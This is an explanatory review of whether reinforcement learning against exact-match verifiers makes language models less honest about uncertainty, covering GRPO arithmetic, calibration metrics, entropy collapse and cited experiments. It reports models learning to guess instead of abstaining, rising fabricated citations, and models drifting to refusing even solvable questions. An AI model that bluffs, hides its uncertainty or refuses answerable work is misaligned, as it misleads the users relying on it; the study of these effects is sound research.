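# Does training against exact-match verifiers make language models less honest about uncertainty?

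## How verifier training works and how uncertainty is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. It learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and solve problems. Much of this later training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

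In mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers, a short program can score a model's responses. An exact-match verifier extracts the final answer and marks it correct only if it matches the reference answer, allowing at most for differences in formatting or algebraic form. *Tulu 3* (2024), a project on open post-training methods, introduced training on these scores as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR was a small change from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which scores each response with a second neural network trained on people's preferences. RLVR replaces that network with a function that returns a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise.

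An exact-match verifier has no grade for "probably", which raises the worry that models trained against it become less honest about what they don't know. This worry combines three claims that need different evidence. Training might make a model's confidence match its accuracy less well than before. It might only leave in place overconfidence that the model already had, which would be less serious. Or it might remove phrases such as "I think" and "I don't know" that tell a reader about uncertainty, regardless of what happens to the model's underlying probabilities.

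### One training step

A training question might ask how many positive divisors 360 has, with 24 as the reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training on such questions at scale. The researchers trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, with no other fine-tuning first. They prompted it to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. At each of 10,400 steps, they posed 32 questions and sampled 16 responses to each. They sampled at temperature 1, drawing tokens from the model's own probabilities without sharpening or flattening them, so the responses to one question could contain different reasoning and end in different answers. Over the run, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

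PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* contains a working verifier for this kind of training. It compares the text between the answer tags with the reference and ignores the reasoning. If the package math-verify is installed, the verifier uses it to test for mathematical equivalence. According to the package's documentation, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, math-verify extracts the answer, converts it into a common symbolic form and compares it with the reference. This test should treat x(x + 1) and x² + x as the same answer. Without the package, the verifier deletes spaces, commas, dollar signs and a few typesetting commands, then requires the two strings to be identical, so "about 24" fails if the reference is "24".

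The PyTorch code then gives a score of 1.0 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer inside correct tags, and 0 if it finds no answer. Guo and colleagues also add a format reward to the accuracy reward. "One for right, zero for wrong" is therefore slightly simplified, though the format reward doesn't depend on the answer's content.

Answer extraction can miss correct answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with the sentence "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while a version trained further with reinforcement learning put the letter B in a typeset box. Both were correct, but a program that checks only the box misses the first. This lowers measured accuracy and also distorts measures of calibration, which all take the right-or-wrong mark as an input. A pretrained model whose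 correct answers go unrecognised will look more overconfident than it is, and training that only teaches it to use the box will then appear to improve its calibration.

The last stage turns the sixteen scores into an adjustment of the model. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it worked with a learned reward model; the same arithmetic serves for a verifier. GRPO compares each response with the other responses to the same question. If response i has the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

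Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less so. Suppose that four of the sixteen responses about 360 end in 24. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With twelve right responses the figures become +0.58 and −1.73. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every response sits exactly at the mean and the question contributes nothing to that step. (Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions with nearly uniform results, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.)

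GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of the response, including the numeral 24, the arithmetic before it and any "probably" along the way. The algorithm clips large changes of probability within an update, and its original form also penalizes drift from a reference model. Some studies omit this penalty, including *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) and *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026), so their models can move further from their starting probabilities.

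### Where uncertainty can show

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Although each reply stated a date as fact, the differences between them show that the model had no settled answer.

One measure of uncertainty is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, called the answer probability. Yaldiz and colleagues use multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks and take the probability of the single token that states the answer. Damani and colleagues average the probabilities of the tokens between the answer tags. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the output.

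Researchers can measure a model's confidence without access to its probabilities by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the most common answer appears. Before counting, they have to group different phrasings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 responses to each question, used a second language model to group those that simple text matching could not handle, and took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence.

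An ordinary user sees the model's text but neither of these quantities. In the text, a model can express uncertainty by stating a confidence such as "30%" next to its answer, hedging with "probably" or "I think", abstaining, as the birthday prompt invited it to do, or giving a less exact answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". For a quantity, the less exact answer would be a range or a rounder number.

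These forms of uncertainty don't have to change together. Damani and colleagues measured two of them in Qwen2.5-7B after RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. When they compared a random right answer with a random wrong one, the right answer was no more likely to have the higher stated confidence, but it had the higher answer probability in 72% of such pairs.

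When a model reasons step by step, a claim that its calibration got worse needs to specify how uncertainty was measured. Once a model has worked through the divisors of 360 and written that there are 24, the token "24" in the answer tags is close to certain, even if the reasoning was shaky. Damani and colleagues give this early commitment as the reason answer probabilities are high. Repeated sampling restarts from the question each time, so it also captures uncertainty in the reasoning. Using that measure, Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned through grade-school mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right, though it made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

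### Calibration, ECE, Brier score and AUROC

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, 70% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues borrow this comparison from the statistician Philip Dawid.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal as a single number. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and takes the absolute difference in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers. It then averages these differences, weighted by bin size. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all answers. Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance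 that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer received higher confidence than every wrong one.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right. All ten fall into one bin, so the ECE is the gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. The AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one. The table compares this case with some variations, using ten equal-width bins for the ECE.

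| Confidence over ten answers | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 6 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all | 6 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 99% on the right ones, 91% on the wrong | 6 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 90% on the right ones, 10% on the wrong | 6 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 90% on all | 8 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

A model that gives every answer 60% confidence has a perfect ECE if 60% of its answers are correct, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The model in the third row gives every correct answer a higher confidence than any wrong one, yet a reader who took its numbers at face value would believe all ten answers. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the numbers.

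The Brier score penalizes both failings. If each answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q for all of them, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). In the first row, miscalibration contributes 0.09, and the other 0.24 would remain whatever single confidence the model reported for all ten answers. Reporting q = p gives the best expected score, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

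The last row of the table matters most for judging RLVR. The model's confidence is the same as in the first row, but it gets more answers right. ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.10 and the Brier score nearly halves, while AUROC stays at 0.5. Training that raises accuracy can therefore lower calibration error even when the model gives every answer, right or wrong, the same 90% confidence.

Yaldiz and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7%, and ECE fell from 29.9 to 24.4 percentage points. When a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, which would put average confidence at about 97% before training and 98% after. Yaldiz and colleagues also attribute most of the drop in ECE to the higher accuracy, because they found that confidence values were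 still clustered near 1.

In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, RLVR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and appeared to improve calibration, lowering the ECE of stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.37, but AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50. After training, the Brier score, the ECE and the share of wrong answers were all 0.37, as they would be if the model stated close to 100% confidence every time.

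Ma and colleagues warn that ECE may fall trivially during reinforcement learning, and they add a variant that measures overconfidence alone by counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The variant has the same problem, since it falls from 0.30 to 0.10 in the worked example, exactly as ECE does. Average confidence and AUROC, reported alongside it, show why ECE fell.

### The calibration of pretrained models

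How much training can harm calibration depends on how good calibration was before. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested pretrained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on lettered multiple-choice questions, comparing the probability a model gave to each letter with how often that letter was correct. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tests, and calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt, but it was sensitive to format. The model had to see the options before choosing, since otherwise it would split the probability of one answer between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

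Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect good calibration from pretraining. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the text that actually came next. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the outputs above some probability threshold, the loss could be lowered by multiplying their probabilities by a common factor and rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. At a minimum of the loss, no such adjustment can help, so the group's total probability must already match how often those outputs occur in the training data. The argument covers only a single threshold, so it doesn't guarantee low ECE.

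Nakkiran and colleagues extend the idea to every level of confidence and to the meaning of whole answers. If a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer to some class of questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from it would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this type is available. They assume that pretraining finds such improvements when they are easy for the model to learn. To learn this one, the model must be able to predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. This is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but not when it requires a long calculation.

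The results of their more than 650 experiments fit the prediction. When pretrained models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated on both trivia and mathematics, with confidence measured by agreement between samples. Model size made no significant difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that size mattered with lettered options. Calibration broke down when pretrained models reasoned step by step about mathematics.

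This good record covers answer probabilities and agreement between samples, but it does not extend to the confidence that a pretrained model writes down. The 0.53 that Damani and colleagues measured on HotpotQA came from Qwen2.5-7B before any reinforcement learning. Cross-entropy trains a model to predict what a human author would have written next, and "I am 90% sure" can be a likely continuation whether or not the answer before it is correct. RLVR replaces cross-entropy with the verifier's mark, which also removes the reason to expect calibrated probabilities. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but it does not rule it out.

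## What a right-or-wrong reward pays for

Suppose a question has three candidate answers, and a model gives A a 50% chance of being right, B 30% and C 20%. Suppose these chances are accurate, so that over many such questions the model's first choice is right half the time. The table shows the average reward for different responses when an exact-match verifier scores a right answer 1 and anything else 0.

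| Response | Chance that it is true | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "B" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "A or B" | 0.8 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 |
| "A" in the tags, "I am 50% confident" outside them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "A" in the tags, "I am 99% confident" outside them | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"A or B" is more likely to be true than any single answer, but it gets no reward because the reference is always one letter. "I don't know" gets no reward either. The last two rows get the same reward as a bare "A". A model therefore loses reward if it expresses uncertainty inside the scored answer, by abstaining or naming two candidates, but any confidence it states outside that answer has no effect on the reward.

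Damani and colleagues object that such a reward scores a lucky guess the same as a confident right answer, and an abstention the same as an error. They conclude that it encourages "overconfident guessing". The table supports the claim about guessing, because guessing scores higher than abstaining. It doesn't support the claim about overconfidence, because a guess labelled 50% gets the same score as one labelled 99%.

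### Guessing against abstaining

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing has the advantage under any binary grader, meaning one that gives every response either 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. The test-taker knows this rule but not which responses earn the 1. Whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answer keys, an abstention never has the highest expected score.

Every possible answer key gives a 1 to at least one response, so the responses' chances of earning a 1 add up to at least one. Since there are finitely many plausible responses, at least one of them has a chance above zero, while an abstention's chance is zero. In game theory terms, guessing weakly dominates abstaining, meaning that a guess never scores less and scores more under some answer key.

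A right-or-wrong reward sets no minimum confidence for answering. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) write the expected reward for answering as q − λ(1 − q), where q is the chance of being right and λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. An exact-match verifier sets λ to zero, so the expected reward is q, and the model gains by answering whenever it has any chance of being right.

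A guess may have only a tiny chance of being right, as with a random guess at someone's birthday, which is right once in 365 tries. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average, from open questions, where guessing helps only if the model has some information about the answer.

Kalai and colleagues' result also doesn't cover hedged answers. They analyze only the decision whether to answer, and acknowledge that hedging, omitting details and asking questions are other ways to signal uncertainty. If a grader accepts "September 30, I think" as a match for September 30, the hedged response earns full marks.

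### A group of eight responses

Expected reward shows which response would pay best, but GRPO changes a model by comparing the responses it actually sampled. Suppose eight responses to one question include three right guesses, three wrong guesses and two abstentions. The mean reward is 0.375. When a group contains only two reward values, as He and colleagues show, the advantages depend solely on the share ρ of responses that received the higher one:

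higher reward: √((1 − ρ)/ρ)  lower reward: −√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is 3/8, so each right guess has an advantage of +1.29, and each wrong guess or abstention has −0.77. Some binary rewards, such as the one in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), give −1 instead of 0 to everything except a right answer. This doesn't change the advantages, which depend only on ρ.

An abstention gets the same advantage as a wrong guess, but abstaining does worse overall than answering. The six attempts have a combined advantage of about +1.5, because the right ones outweigh the wrong ones, and the two abstentions together have about −1.5. The update therefore makes the model more likely to attempt the question, even though half of its attempts were wrong.

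Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, calculate the average size of such a push when a model opens its response with one of two verdicts. They use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For n responses, if the model gives the first verdict with probability h, the push towards it is

(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (expected reward of the first verdict − expected reward of the second)

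The same formula applies to a choice between answering and abstaining. If attempts are right half the time and the model abstains 25% of the time, the push towards answering is 7 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.66. At an abstention rate of 1%, it is 0.03. The push weakens as abstentions become rare, because few groups still contain one, but it always favours answering.

### Questions the model never gets right

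When every response in a group fails, the rewards teach the model nothing. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remains, if the training uses one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics questions that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had answered correctly in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantage signal vanished, and the drift penalty dominated the updates.

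GRPO therefore trains the model not to abstain on questions it sometimes gets right. On the birthday question, only about 2% of groups of eight random guesses would include the right date. In the other 98%, a wrong date and an "I don't know" would both have an advantage of zero.

A format reward, such as the PyTorch verifier's 0.1 for a wrong answer inside the correct tags, can remove this protection. Suppose six responses put a wrong guess in the tags and two decline to answer without using them. GRPO magnifies the small difference in reward by dividing by the standard deviation, giving each wrong guess an advantage of +0.58 and each refusal −1.73. The model would learn to guess on a question it had never answered correctly. A refusal inside the tags would receive the same 0.1 as a wrong guess, so training would not favor the guess over it.

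Exact-match grading rewards guessing on some training questions even though the prompt lacks the information needed to answer them. Damani and colleagues modified HotpotQA so that one third of the examples lacked one of the two relevant paragraphs and another third lacked both, but they still graded responses by exact match. A model could earn the reward by guessing the missing fact or remembering it from pretraining, but not by pointing out that it was missing.

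If a question has no answer at all, no response can be right, so apart from format rewards there is nothing to train abstention away. A model that stops declining such questions must have picked up the habit of answering from other questions. This is possible because all questions share the same parameters. In Bottman and Oblomkov's account, each training question shifts the model's behaviour on any other question by an amount that depends on the push it produces and on how similar the two questions' gradients are. (A gradient here is the direction in which a small change of the parameters most increases the odds of a given verdict.)

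Their experiments with code show how strong this spillover can be. Two models had to judge whether a Python function was correct. The verdict "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed, so it could never earn one on a correct function. The verdict "correct" always earned a smaller reward, without any check. When the researchers made the expected reward for attempting to prove a bug three times as large as the reward for "correct", the models ended up calling about half of the correct functions buggy. The habit had spread to functions where the reward favoured the opposite verdict. Exact-match training does even less to stop guessing from spreading to unanswerable questions, because its reward never favours abstaining. The size of the spillover will depend on the task, so the experiment shows only that the mechanism exists.

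### How accuracy scores select models

Developers also use binary grading to compare finished models. Ravikumar distinguishes this selection from the training signal because a reward changes a model's parameters, whereas a benchmark influences which models get released. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that differ only in that one indicates when it is unsure, while the other always guesses. The guesser will score higher on any test that counts only right answers.

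To see how common such tests are, they examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025. Eight came from two curated leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were the programming benchmark SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. Nine of the ten used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. But its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" can score below a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues add that language-model graders sometimes accept long but incorrect solutions, which further rewards bluffing.

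Ten popular benchmarks can't represent all testing. The wider HELM collection includes the Bias Benchmark for QA, where many questions give too little information to identify a culprit and the correct answer is that the culprit can't be determined. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues complain that the scores that dominate rankings don't reflect such results.

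Their example comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models in the announcement of their paper:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

An accuracy ranking puts o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini makes almost three times as many errors. When gpt-5-thinking-mini gives an answer, it is right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini. A ranking can therefore favour a model that guesses. We can't tell from these figures why o4-mini guesses, since the two models differ in more than one way, and Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

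### From incentive to effect

Knowing which answers a reward favors doesn't settle what a model will learn from it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes of hallucination but don't separate them empirically. Separating them is difficult, as Naboulsi's own study shows. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in pretrained models to 56.7% after further training, but that might be because the models became better at following requests for citations. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward is responsible would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

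Wei and colleagues ran such an experiment on abstention, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. After GRPO with a binary reward, right answers rose from 40.1% to 42.8%, wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 57.2%, and abstentions fell from 15.4% to zero. When the researchers instead used GRPO with a reward that ranked abstentions above errors, the model abstained on 45% of the questions. *KARL* (2026) also reports that GRPO with a binary reward raised accuracy and eliminated abstention on the NQ dataset.

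Fine-tuning on examples that always end in an answer can evidently teach a model never to abstain, just as a binary reward can. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model directly on the reference answers, without reinforcement learning, abstention again fell to zero and accuracy dropped to 28.9%.

A model may also fail to learn the response that would earn the most reward. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that penalize wrong answers. A model maximizing such a reward would answer whenever its chance of being right was high enough. But they prove that under certain conditions, gradient training instead drives a model towards refusing everything. In their experiments, models stopped answering questions that they could still solve within ten update steps of training.

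A reward that depends only on correctness gives a model no direct incentive to raise or lower its stated confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) observes that such a reward does nothing to reduce confidence in wrong answers. By the same reasoning, it does nothing to turn a stated 50% into 99%. During training, Damani and colleagues asked their RLVR model only for reasoning and an answer. They first requested a confidence when they tested it, so the near-certainty they found must have been a side effect.

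A right-or-wrong reward can affect how a model expresses uncertainty, depending on where in the response the uncertainty appears. Suppose half of a model's responses to a question open with "I'm not sure" and reach the right answer 25% of the time, while the others reach it 75% of the time. In a group of eight, Bottman and Oblomkov's formula gives a push of 7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.75) = −0.875 against the hedge. Training would discourage the hedge because it was a good warning that the answer might be wrong. A confidence written after the answer cannot affect whether the answer is right, so the average push on it is zero. That confidence could still shift because of chance differences between samples or changes learned elsewhere in the response, and the reward would not correct the shift.

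The reward does, however, directly affect how a model should distribute its answers. If the model in the opening example samples A, B and C in proportion to the chances it gives them, it will be right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. If it always answers A, it will be right 50% of the time, so the reward favours giving the same answer on every attempt. When the model samples in proportion, the share of samples that answer A matches A's 50% chance of being right. When it always answers A, that share rises to 100%, but A's chance of being right is still 50%.

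Ma and colleagues call overconfidence a structural consequence of RLVR and support this with a proposition about mode collapse, the concentration of probability on a few responses. Their argument is plausible for answer probabilities and agreement between samples, where the reward favors concentration, but it doesn't explain why a model that used to write "50%" should begin to write "99%".

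## How training changes the model's answer probabilities

A right-or-wrong reward favours giving the same answer on every attempt, and GRPO pushes a model towards this through a feedback loop. The verifier can reward only responses the model samples, which are mostly ones that were already likely. When one of them is right, the update makes it more likely, so the model samples it more often in later groups and the verifier rewards it again.

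Suppose a model reaches the right answer by one route 50% of the time and by a second route 30% of the time, and fails the other 20%. The mean reward is 0.8, so if GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, a success has an advantage of +0.2 and a failure −0.8. On average, training changes the raw score of each outcome in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is +0.10 for the first route, +0.06 for the second and −0.16 for failure. The more common route therefore gains more, even though the verifier gives both routes the same reward. Chance can widen the gap, since about 6% of groups of eight sampled answers contain no example of the second route.

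### How quickly entropy falls

Researchers usually track this concentration with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is the average of −log p over those tokens, weighted by each token's probability p. If three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the entropy is 1.03, and if one token has a probability of 100%, it is zero.

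Rewarding a token can lower or raise entropy, depending on the token's probability. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the threshold for a small update as e^(−H), where H is the current entropy. Entropy falls if the rewarded token's probability is above the threshold and rises if it is below. In the three-token example the threshold is 0.36, so rewarding the 50% token lowers entropy and rewarding the 30% token raises it.

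Over a whole run, entropy falls if the rewards go mostly to tokens that were already likely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, where the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training. The covariance was highest early on, which Cui and colleagues take as a sign that the model's confidence was well calibrated at that stage. If they are right, entropy falls fastest while the model's probabilities are still a good guide to what is correct.

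Cui and colleagues trained 11 pretrained models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Entropy fell to near zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps, rising to 94% and 93% by step 800. They fitted accuracy R to entropy H with the curve R = −a·e^H + b, and describe the models as trading entropy for performance. They add that the pattern may not be universal, because studies with other models or other kinds of training data have found different patterns.

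This trade-off is avoidable. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B under many settings, some of which are shown below. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics benchmarks, and the model scored 20.4% before this training.

| Training | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch of responses | 0.118 | 44.1% |
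| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus that holds entropy near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% |

Final entropy differs by a factor of 60 across these runs, but accuracy differs by only about three percentage points. A higher clipping limit preserves entropy because it lets rare tokens that led to a right answer gain more probability in one update. The runs in the last two rows test the feedback loop directly. Learning only from successes produced the lowest entropy in the table. Learning only from failures produced the highest, because lowering the probability of a wrong token the model favored spreads that probability over the alternatives.

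### What a model loses with its entropy

A model can have low entropy because it is accurate rather than falsely confident. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of eight equally likely wrong answers. The entropy of its whole response is 1.73 nats. If training removes the errors, entropy drops to zero, but the only responses lost are wrong ones.

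Yu, Li and Wu (2026) show in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that total entropy is exactly the sum of the uncertainty about whether the response will be right, the variety among right responses and the variety among wrong ones, with the last two weighted by how often right and wrong responses occur. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six RLVR algorithms and sorted the correct solutions by mathematical strategy. The trained models kept between 84% and almost 100% of the original variety, measured as an effective number of strategies. GRPO kept 94% in the smaller model and 90% in the larger. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between algorithms mean little.

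Their comparison of right and wrong responses bears more directly on honesty. On questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time, the wrong responses had higher token entropy in all 12 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in ten of them. A trained model's probabilities can therefore still give some indication of an error.

Training seems to weaken that warning, though. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally assigned higher probabilities to its correct responses. After GRPO, both kinds were more probable and the gap between them was narrower. An entropy bonus reduced both changes, and an entropy penalty increased them. Because the researchers changed entropy deliberately, this is better evidence of its effect than a correlation would be. The narrower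 gap is a loss of discrimination, which AUROC measures. The researchers call the result miscalibration, but we can't tell from the gap whether confidence moved further from accuracy, which itself more than doubled.

### Rising confidence in Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence on the 2024 AIME, with eight samples per problem. During training, mean confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

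The paper's formula for confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, but the reported values are much more likely to be averages per token. The product for a 1,000-token response would reach 0.88 only if its tokens had an average probability of about 0.9999. If the values are averages, the rise from 0.88 to 0.98 means that the average −log p per token fell from 0.13 to 0.02, which is the familiar loss of entropy in different units. "Confidence" would then measure how predictable the whole response was, including the reasoning, rather than the chance that the answer is right.

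Ma and colleagues also report that the overconfident part of the calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They present these as AIME figures, but their results table lists them as averages over five mathematics benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME alone, the overconfident part rose from 0.431 to 0.505. Ordinary ECE, averaged over the five benchmarks, fell from 0.311 to 0.248.

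These numbers are inconsistent. Under the printed definitions, the overconfident part of ECE can't be larger than ECE, so the 0.362 must come from another formula, perhaps one that averages over the overconfident bins alone. The ECE of 0.370 for the 2024 AIME after training is also too low for a model with 98% mean confidence and 42.5% accuracy, since ECE can't be smaller than the difference between the two. Accuracy on that test rose by 15 percentage points, more than mean confidence did, so the two moved closer together.

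The rise in confidence is therefore better supported than the rise in calibration error. AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidence values, fell on four of the five benchmarks, and its average fell from 0.796 to 0.749. This is consistent with the narrowing gap that Jin and colleagues found.

### Whether the reward demands a single response

Ma and colleagues offer a proof that this concentration follows from the objective. They argue that, without an entropy bonus, any policy that maximizes expected accuracy puts all its probability on one correct response.

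As stated, the proposition is false whenever a question has more than one correct response. Expected accuracy is the total probability of the correct responses. If two responses are correct, a model that gives each of them 50% is right every time, and so is a model that gives one of them 100%. The proof relies on a linear programming theorem that guarantees a best solution at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where one response has all the probability, but the theorem doesn't rule out best solutions elsewhere. The paper's appendix states that any distribution over the correct responses reaches the same optimum.

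The objective requires every response to end in the right answer, but it rewards all the texts that lead there equally. When a model settles on one of them, the cause is the training process, in which the more common route gains probability faster, as in the example of the two routes, and a route that the model doesn't sample gets no reward. This is also why adjusting the clipping limit could stop the entropy loss without changing the objective.

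A model that puts all its probability on one answer to each training question isn't overconfident if those answers are always correct. It would be overconfident if it were just as certain on new questions and got some of them wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that certainty carries over to similar inputs because a model's outputs change smoothly with its input, whereas the right answer can change abruptly. For example, 360 has 24 divisors and 361 has three, so a model trained to be certain of "24" for 360 might stay certain of it for 361. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how far the certainty extends, and a model that works through the factors may well distinguish the two cases.

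### Overconfidence from before the training

Yaldiz and colleagues compared the confidence of models on new questions after GRPO and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the correct label directly. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of models on 500 CommonsenseQA questions and also tested it on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science. They trained another set on 500 examples from OpenAI's moderation data, where the task is to label a message safe or unsafe, and also tested it on XSTest, which checks whether models mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones. The table gives accuracy and ECE, both in percent, for the smallest model.

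| Test | Before: accuracy / ECE | Supervised: accuracy / ECE | GRPO: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.8 / 19.0 | 79.2 / 4.6 | 86.2 / 11.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 82.2 / 16.2 | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 |
| XSTest | 74.9 / 23.0 | 76.0 / 11.9 | 79.8 / 20.2 |

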